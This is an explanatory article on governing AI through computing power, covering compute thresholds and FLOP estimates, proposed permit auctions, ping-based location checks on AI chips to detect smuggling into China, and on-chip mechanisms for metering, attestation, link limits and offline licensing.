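# Verification hardware and permit auctions for governing AI compute

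## Why govern AI through computing power?

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", it uses. Governments already do this in simple ways, by restricting chip exports, subsidising data centres and attaching legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Researchers have proposed two further tools. Verification hardware is any device or chip feature that gives an outsider evidence of where AI chips are or what they are doing. A compute permit is a right to use a stated amount of compute under an overall limit, and in several proposals a regulator would auction these permits. The first location checks on chips are entering use in 2026, while permit auctions are still only proposals.

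An AI chip here means a data-centre processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks very fast. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Building a leading model takes thousands of these chips, which developers wire into a cluster that works as a single machine. Clusters are used for both training and inference. Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of data through the chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or write a program. A training run takes vastly more compute than a single answer, but models produce so many answers that inference takes most of the total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

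Developers buy all this compute because using more of it has produced better models. Performance on the task a model trains for, such as predicting the next word, improves in a regular way as compute grows, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, and by early 2024 it had grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years.

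### What makes compute governable

Compute matters for AI, but so do data, algorithms and talent, so its importance alone doesn't make it a good thing to regulate. Sastry and colleagues set out the standard case for regulating compute, based on four properties: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

AI data centres are detectable mostly because they are large buildings that use a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding storage and cooling. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and a working data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. It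 would be hard to hide much of this capacity, though Sastry and colleagues concede that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. More importantly, they caution that a satellite image doesn't show which models run in a data centre, or whether its machines are doing AI work at all.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip busy with one job also can't do another at the same time. An algorithm has neither property, because anyone can copy it once it is public. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

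Computing power is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their rated speed, but has no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team.

The AI chip supply chain depends on very few companies at several stages. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Chip design is becoming somewhat less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. On the wider measure of all AI compute shipped, which includes Google's own chips, Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share at about 65.5% for the last quarter of 2025.

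Ownership is also concentrated. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold over 70% of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies hold just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. A regulator who wanted to know about most large training runs could therefore start with these few owners.

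Rules on these chips would also leave most computing unaffected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulation could be narrow because high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

### Counting the compute in a training run

Working out how much compute a run used takes four numbers. The European Commission (2025) gives the formula in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models:

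compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × share of peak achieved × time (seconds)

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind neural networks perform. FLOP measures an amount of work and is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures speed.

Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, which is close to the 989 trillion that the Commission assumes for an H100. Chips in a big run spend a good part of their time waiting for memory or for each other, so suppose they achieve 40% of the peak. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, gives 30–50% as typical. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds. So:

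10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost exactly the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its provider, once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The run is small by the standards of leading developers. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at over 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, and the 10,000 chips in the example would need more than nine months to do that much computation.

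If only the share of peak changes, the total is 7.8 × 10^24 at 30%, which is below the threshold for the presumption, and 1.3 × 10^25 at 50%, which is above it. An outsider can count chips and read their peak speed off a data sheet, but the hours and the share of peak come from the operator. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. It also allows a second method, which for many language models comes to roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend that regulators ask for both figures, because a large gap between them may point to a false report. This would catch a careless liar, but a careful one would make the two figures agree, since both start from numbers that the developer supplies.

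### Evidence from hardware, quantity and price from permits

Verification hardware is meant to replace some of those self-reported numbers. Its basic technique is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. This requires a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The chip signs with a private key that stays inside it. The verifier receives the public key beforehand and can use it to check the signature but not to produce one.

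O'Gara and colleagues describe a version for compute accounting in which a meter in the chip records a measure such as clock cycles, a protected part of the chip signs the reading with the private key, and the verifier checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the reading came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way. To stop an operator from reusing an old reply, the verifier can first send a random number that the chip must include in what it signs.

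Attestation has at least two weaknesses. Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can sign false reports with it. Attestation also covers only the chips that submit reports, so valid reports from 10,000 chips provide no evidence about another 5,000 in a different building.

Permits limit how much compute developers use, and are modeled on the carbon market. A regulator caps the total compute allowed in a period, and each permit covers a share of it. If the cap were 10^27 FLOP a year, the month-long run in the example would need 1% of the permits. In an auction, developers bid for the number of permits they want at various prices, and the regulator can look for the clearing price, at which demand equals supply. If permits are tradable, a developer who needs fewer than it bought can sell the rest. Bidding and trading set a permit price that reflects how much developers value the compute.

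Verification hardware and permit auctions can each be used without the other. A chip that can prove it is in Singapore helps enforce an export rule even if there is no cap on compute. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, written for the World Economic Forum, Christoph (2026) sketches a permit system that would rely on random audits and escalating penalties, and points out that cloud companies already meter and bill by the chip-hour. Such a system needs some evidence of how much compute people use, but invoices could provide it.

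Verification hardware and permit auctions are most closely linked when the hardware enforces limits as well as providing evidence. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that work only with a valid licence, a cryptographic key from a regulator that expires after a set amount of computation. The regulator could issue these keys to permit holders, and a chip would stop working when the permit ran out.

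### Where the proposals came from

Hwang was among the first to draw attention to compute as a way to govern AI, in 2018. Compute became a legal criterion in October 2023, when US Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the government of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That order has since been revoked, but the EU's compute threshold remains in force.

The 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues then collected the options. Its nineteen authors, several of them at OpenAI, disagreed about which ideas were desirable. Their list included an international chip registry, remote enforcement through hardware, and changing the overall pace of AI progress. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, suggests that governments could change the pace by buying a large reserve of compute and using it to adjust how much reaches the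 economy. This resembles the cap, but uses a stockpile instead of the permits that later authors proposed.

Work on verification hardware came first. O'Gara and colleagues' report grew out of a workshop in August 2024, and the UN board's brief followed in June 2025. By April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had surveyed twenty mechanisms. The permit proposals mostly date from 2026. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which aims at efficiency, appeared in January, and Christoph's article followed in February. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which permits to build both compute and robots would be auctioned.

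### "Compute is not harm"

Christoph wants a permit system but acknowledges the main objection to it, that "compute is not harm". A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, but the harm from a FLOP depends on what it is used for. A month of computing on one cluster could produce a weather model or a tool for hacking hospitals.

Training compute can understate a model's danger as well as overstate it. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. A dangerous model trained with that much compute would fall below every threshold now in use for general-purpose models. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that existing limits leave enough compute for several kinds of harmful campaign, and that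 lowering them would disrupt ordinary work that uses similar amounts, such as transcribing calls or recognising objects for self-driving cars. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that training compute does not indicate how widely people will use a model, and much of the harm depends on that.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually accept nearly all of these objections and treat compute as a proxy for identifying models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. Erben and colleagues consider it the best measure available before a model is deployed, because a regulator can have the figure before training begins. They would use it to find the ten or twenty most advanced models, which people would then examine. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute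 Governance* (2025) prefers compute to capability tests as the trigger, arguing that tests miss failures nobody thought to test for. Hooker, however, quoted in the April 2026 survey, thinks hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing.

The reply seems good enough as a defence of reporting thresholds. If the proxy wrongly flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork and an evaluation. The reply works less well for permits, because a cap makes the developer buy permits for the harmless run or prevents the run. Christoph's answer is a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits a run needs according to an independent assessment. At a multiplier of 1.5, the example run would need 1.5% of the cap. This helps, but it brings back the subjective judgement of models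 that counting FLOP was supposed to avoid. The alternative is to defend the cap as a limit on the total scale or speed of AI development. Then it matters less which run is dangerous, and the argument is about whether slowing everyone is justified.

A newer form of the objection concerns inference. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that capability increasingly comes from what happens after training, such as letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. A capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 if the model does more work per answer. Ansari would keep training thresholds only as a first screen. This argument weakens the case for training-run permits in particular. A permit to install chips would cover both training and inference on those chips, though it would still miss the small models that people run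 on their own computers.

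## How can a chip prove where it is?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taiwan in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

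The way companies sell chips makes diversion easier. Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, mostly outside the United States, before it reaches a user. In a typical scheme, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, looks for such schemes through trade data, intelligence, tips and inspections abroad. BIS has no routine way to locate a particular chip once it has left the exporter. Location verification would provide one that doesn't rely on the owner's word.

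### How many chips go missing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one, and the central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips. It would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

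Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and the other on sales in China. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. Epoch lowered that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the volume each one handles, added an allowance for buyers who don't use a vendor, and got about 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates.

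The allowance for unnoticed smuggling is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that public cases capture about 25% of diversion, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Compared with its value at 25%, the export-end total would be less than a third as large at 80% and two and a half times as large at 10%.

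Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, put the number at 140,000 chips for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the Grunewald and Fist figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of their method for the Chinese end of its estimate. Customs records are a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but customs totals can't show which servers held restricted chips.

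The cases that researchers can document individually are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. That is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian customs figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, since it counted only chips that the documents named. The findings are therefore better evidence of the routes chips take than of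 the total number moved.

C4ADS also found that the ultimate owners of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, may have ties to China. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 went to China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would keep investigating. A working location check could have given Nvidia a list, much earlier, of the chips that were not responding from Megaspeed's data centres.

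### Timing a reply

The method that most researchers favour is ping-based location verification. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly must be nearby. The verifier needs a server at a known place, called a landmark, and the public key of each chip it wants to check. For a chip that belongs in a Singapore data centre, the check runs as follows:

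1. A landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, known as the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and uses the public key to confirm that the reply came from the right chip.
4. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new each time, as in any remote attestation. Otherwise a computer near the landmark could immediately send back an old reply while the chip was somewhere else.

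The conversion in the last step is:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, then:

300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km

The chip is therefore within 600 km of the landmark. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. Any reply that arrives within about 13 milliseconds would rule out China.

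A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a request from Singapore, however good its connection. This result assumes that the private key is still inside the chip, which depends on how well the hardware protects it.

A slow reply proves little. Suppose the chip really is in Singapore but takes 40 milliseconds to answer. The bound is then 6,000 km, a radius that covers nearly all of China. The owner may have done nothing wrong, because delay has ordinary causes. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, cables rarely run straight, routers hold messages back when traffic is heavy, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond, whatever the cause, adds 150 km to the bound.

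The landmark can reduce the problem by pinging the chip many times and keeping the fastest reply, because one quick reply is enough to prove that the chip is close. Using several landmarks also helps, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap, as does placing landmarks near the data centres in question. Even so, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the accuracy of delay-based methods as roughly 10 to 1,000 km.

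A verifier can get a tighter estimate by assuming that the signal went through ordinary fibre. The 4-millisecond reply would then put the chip within about 400 km instead of 600 km. But IAPS points out that an owner with a private fibre line can get faster replies than public networks allow, so an estimate based on typical internet speeds could place a chip closer than it is. The looser speed-of-light bound doesn't have this weakness.

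The accuracy a regulator needs depends on how far the chip's claimed location is from China. Singapore is easy to verify because it is far away. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive the chip's reply within a millisecond, including signing time, to rule out China by the speed of light alone. The Hanoi case matters because Vietnam is one of the countries on the routes that C4ADS traced.

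IAPS considered it easier to prove that a chip is outside a restricted country than to find a chip that could be anywhere. It thought designers should probably add the first capability as soon as possible, while the second still had unresolved issues. The think tank CNAS (2025) also recommended the first, as software that would let an owner prove that a chip isn't in China.

The approach is appealing partly because existing chips can already sign their replies. Transformer describes a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s, with the landmarks running on Google Cloud servers. This is good evidence that the check works when everyone cooperates, but it doesn't test whether a smuggler with money and engineers could defeat it.

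### Why GPS is unsuitable

Phones use GPS to find their position to within a few metres. One reason to settle for a circle hundreds of kilometres wide when locating chips is that GPS signals are weak and often don't get through the walls of a data centre.

The more serious problem with GPS is that a receiver works out its own position and then reports it. A smuggler who wants to mislead the verifier controls the building where the receiver sits, so he can feed it fake signals. IAPS says that faking GPS signals can cost as little as $200. In a ping check, a landmark outside the owner's control does the measuring.

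Methods that infer a position from nearby phone masts, Wi-Fi routers or internet addresses have a similar weakness, because they depend on public infrastructure that was not designed to resist deception. IAPS thought GPS and these network methods might be enough for a company very worried about getting caught, such as one under close supervision, but would not be enough for anyone with a real incentive to cheat.

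Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative to verifying absolute position, in which systems keep checking whether their neighbours are still there. Moving one unnoticed would require moving the whole group. This could expose the removal of a few servers from a working data centre, but it would do less against shipments diverted before installation, when the chips have no neighbours yet.

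### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares all these options. It judges each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Repeatability is easy to overlook, but it matters because a chip can be shipped elsewhere within a month of passing a check.

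The researchers looked at physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which covers GPS, network-based methods and pings. Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Video inspections are insecure, for example, because an owner can stage a walkthrough or generate the footage with AI, as Avellar warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a later IAPS study.

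The table sets CSET's verdicts beside the accuracy ranges from the 2024 IAPS paper.

| Method | Accuracy | Main weakness | Meets CSET's four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3–100 m | Easy to fake, weak signal indoors | No |
| Nearby networks and transmitters | 50–500 m | Relies on insecure public infrastructure | No |
| Ping timing | 10–1,000 km | Coarse, needs landmarks nearby | Yes |
| Video inspection | No range given | Owner can stage or fake it | No |
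| Physical inspection | No range given | Takes a lot of labour and money | Yes |

Only the least precise of the three geolocation methods passes. This makes sense for export control, because BIS mostly needs to know which country a chip is in, so being hard to fake matters more than precision.

The CSET researchers compared the costs of the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and calculating how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not beat pings in any scenario. The large number of scenarios is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all come from one model and share its assumptions, but the result at least doesn't depend on one particular choice of inputs. It is also unsurprising, because once the landmarks are running, pinging another thousand chips costs very little, whereas an inspector has to travel to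 every new site.

CSET recommends a central ping system to produce leads and physical inspections to follow them up. Avellar similarly recommends pings as the first line of detection, with a video call or a visit when something looks wrong. Nvidia has now adopted a version of this approach for its foreign customers. It requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software and is adding on-site checks, according to Udinmwen in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

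Inspections also have limits. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes a $120 million order big enough to require an on-site visit from Nvidia staff.

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make location verification compulsory. CSET advises BIS to begin by letting companies use any method that meets the four criteria. After a testing period, BIS could make one method compulsory or leave the choice open. Under CSET's proposal, a single body would track where every chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and report any that turned up elsewhere. If resellers reported on their own chips instead, those involved in smuggling would be responsible for reporting it.

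CSET would also have a third party, certified by BIS, run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results. A chip designer in that role would have a conflict of interest, because it would be gathering evidence against its own customers. Avellar notes that BIS has no system for accrediting outside auditors, so it would have to create one first. The choice of operator also matters because the role carries power.

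The CSET researchers are lukewarm about the benefits. They think location checks would help enforcement by generating leads and forcing smugglers to spend money on evading them. Some smugglers might give up, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that there is no way to know how many. The researchers also warn in their report that the method has significant shortcomings, which limit its net value and have received too little attention.

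### Why the cost estimates differ

CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". That sounds considerably higher than IAPS's 2024 estimate that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

The estimates seem to differ mainly in how much of the system they cover. The IAPS figure assumes that the chips need no new hardware, and it must also assume that the network of landmarks is small or mostly uses existing servers. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for only 13 servers over three years. This might be enough to watch a few countries where smuggling is common, but it would not cover the world.

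The number of landmarks a system needs depends on what it has to prove. Research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide, and a network focused on the countries around China could be much smaller. Renting space on cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, would lower the cost further.

CSET's estimate covers a larger system, which needs an independent operator for the servers, a record of where each chip should be, and inspectors to visit when a chip fails its check. Staff would probably account for much of the cost. The early IAPS figure is therefore best read as the cost of getting a basic version of the technology working, and it is a poor guide to the cost of enforcing a rule with it.

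Even the larger server figure, $12.5 million, is half a percent of the $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips that the biggest US indictment so far alleges were diverted. Cost is therefore a weaker objection to trying location checks than the fact that nobody knows how many smugglers they would catch.

### What a passed check leaves unknown

A ping shows only that a chip is close enough to a landmark. Burga, a supporter of the idea at the Institute for Progress, told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal neither the customer's work nor the chip's exact position. This should reassure customers who worry about spying, but it also means the check can't distinguish a chip training a dangerous model from one forecasting the weather.

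The check also can't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in a Malaysian data centre over the internet while every chip stays where its paperwork says it is. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes this kind of compute. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, which is true for remote rental. Identifying the customer requires other methods, such as the checks on company ownership and declared business that Avellar recommends.

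The same article argues that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale, because they sit inside servers within layers of opaque infrastructure. This objection seems less convincing against pings, because the verifier doesn't have to trace a chip through those layers if the chip itself can reply. The chip does need a network connection, though, so an operator who keeps a cluster off the internet for security would have to let it connect to the landmark.

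Even if a check locates a chip's key, the chip itself may be somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel note that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key, and propose recognising each chip by the physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

The hardest case is a chip that stops replying. It may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off, in storage or behind a faulty router. If BIS monitors a million exported chips and 1% are offline for innocent reasons in a given week, it has 10,000 missing replies to explain. IAPS expects regulators to look at groups of chips, which helps because a whole shipment that stops replying at once is more suspicious than a few scattered chips. Someone still has to investigate, and Avellar describes BIS as short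 of money and dependent on outdated technology.

A smuggler could also delay every reply until the bound on the chip's location covered half the globe. AI Frontiers points out that such a vague result would look suspicious, but a very bad connection could produce one too.

Chips also can't respond to pings while they are in a crate, which is a serious gap because smugglers usually divert them in transit. A ping system would reveal the diversion only later, when the chips failed to report from their destination. US authorities have tried to detect diversion in transit by hiding tracking devices in selected shipments, according to Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and even inside the servers. Reuters could not determine how often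 investigators use them.

Pings can't locate a chip that has stopped responding. IAPS suggests deterring this through "region locking", in which a chip slows down or stops working if the verifier can't confirm where it is. Printer makers already do something similar with ink cartridges. Region locking would make a smuggled chip much less valuable to its buyer, but it would do the same to an honest customer's chip during a network failure. AI Frontiers says a secure version may need more extensive changes to the chips than a simple location check.

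## How can a chip report or limit its own work?

A location check doesn't show what a chip is computing. To address this, researchers have proposed four on-chip mechanisms. Usage metering and code attestation report what the chip has done, while link limits and offline licensing restrict what it can do.

A chip can report its work by signing a statement, which the verifier checks. It can also limit its work by continuing only after it has checked a permission signed by a regulator.

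| Mechanism | What the chip measures | Signed message | What it achieves | On current chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage metering | Operations, clock cycles or energy | Meter reading, from chip to verifier | Proves how much work the chip did | Counters exist, but the operator can alter them |
| Code attestation | Fingerprint of the loaded software | Fingerprint, from chip to verifier | Proves which software the chip loaded | Yes, with limits on scale |
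| Link limits | Identities of connected chips | Permission to connect, from regulator to chip | Prevents large clusters | No |
| Offline licensing | Work done under the current licence | Licence, from regulator to chip | Prevents unlicensed use | No, though Intel sells a similar feature |

### Counting the work

O'Gara and colleagues list several things a chip could measure to track its work: arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, data exchanged with other chips, energy, and clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits). Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, prefers clock cycles. Every AI chip can count them, they closely track how long a chip has been in use, and a chip probably has several clocks whose readings it can compare to detect tampering.

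Cycles are only a rough guide to compute, though. Suppose the 10,000 chips in the first section's month-long run each complete 1.7 billion cycles a second. Over 30 days, each chip would count 4.4 × 10^15 cycles. At full speed the cluster could do 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but it did only 1.04 × 10^25 because the chips achieved 40% of their peak. The cycle count would have been the same at 30% or 50%. With a signed cycle count, the verifier would not have to rely on the operator's report of hours used, but would still have to estimate the share of peak the chips achieved. A trustworthy count of arithmetic operations would give the total directly.

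The choice of unit also determines which rules a chip can enforce. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes hardware budgets for AI agents, points out that a chip can attest only to quantities it can meter, such as FLOP, tokens or running time. A regulator who set a budget in a more abstract unit could not enforce it on the chip.

Counters for many of these quantities already exist. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 tracks FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and the data passing through its connections. But these counters are meant for debugging, and Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the readings, and that the H100 has no sealed log. Having the chip sign a reading doesn't help if the reading is already false. O'Gara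 and colleagues would ideally collect the readings in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including the owner's software.

Monfared and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't need trusted counters. The verifier sends the chip a surprise task, such as multiplying two large random matrices, and times the answer. Matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of a language model's arithmetic, so a chip that is already running a model has to share the same circuits with the test and tends to answer late. The tests detected such delays, but Monfared and colleagues treat them as hints about usage rather than proof. The tasks also take up chip time and power, and a late answer doesn't reveal what else the chip was running.

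### Identifying the software

A meter measures how much work a chip did, but not what kind. Code attestation can narrow down the kind of work by identifying the software the chip loaded. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the basic code that runs the hardware. The system then computes a hash of the loaded software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the hardware. The verifier compares the hash with those of the versions it has approved. A match proves that this chip loaded the approved version.

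Companies already use this kind of technology for their own purposes. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) gives the example of Google, which remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The H100 can produce attestation reports too.

The fingerprint of a general-purpose program isn't very informative by itself, because the same training software can produce a translator or a hacking tool, depending on the data. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a fuller method that the company EQTY Lab is working on. Keys in the server's processors sign a temporary key and a record of the software loaded at the start. The temporary key then signs all the code and data that the operator loads later. An auditor who receives the complete logs can check them against the signatures and see how the developer trained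 the model.

This has two drawbacks. The developer has to show the auditor its logs, which may contain trade secrets. The operator can also run different software on the same chips at another time without reporting it.

Scale is another problem, because a leading training run uses thousands of chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cited a 2025 report that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet support jobs spread across several chips. Nvidia had said it would add support in its next generation, so the limit may have eased since. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that most protected computing still happens on ordinary processors, not AI chips.

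A verifier could also infer the type of work from power use, memory traffic and similar signals, without seeing any code. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them on operators who disguise their work. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that an operator could disguise work by mixing in irrelevant computation.

### Limiting how many chips work together

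The chips in a large training run have to exchange data very quickly, so a regulator could try to prevent such runs by restricting the connections between chips, while leaving smaller jobs alone. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs for this.

In the simpler option, a "fixed set", the manufacturer groups chips into a pod, where they can exchange data at full speed only with each other. One proposal would limit traffic leaving the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 gigabytes per second over the fast links between H100s. The drawback is that chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the operator has to be able to replace them.

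The alternative is an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can connect to. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identities of the chips it connects to, and accepts no more of them than its current permission allows. The regulator can raise or lower the cap by issuing a new permission.

Encryption could enforce either limit. If a chip encrypts everything it sends, only chips with the right key can use the data, so whoever hands out the keys decides which chips can work together. The H100 has encryption circuits for the connection to its server but not for the faster links between chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting those links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

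No AI chip on sale has built-in limits on its links to other chips, and such limits may be less useful by the time one does. A developer can train copies of a model on separate clusters and merge the results periodically, which needs much less communication. O'Gara and colleagues warn that someone who broke the protection on just a few chips could use them to connect clusters. By April 2026, start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Leading models are much larger, but as these methods improve, limits on links will restrict training less.

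### Offline licensing

A licence limits how much work a chip can do, whatever it is connected to. It is a small signed file that can arrive by any route, even email, so the chip itself needs no internet connection. In Petrie's 2024 design, licensing works as follows:

1. The chip's owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and asks for a licence.
2. The regulator writes a file containing that identity number, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10^15 clock cycles, and signs it with a private key.
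3. The chip checks the signature using the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the identity number is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter runs down as the chip works.
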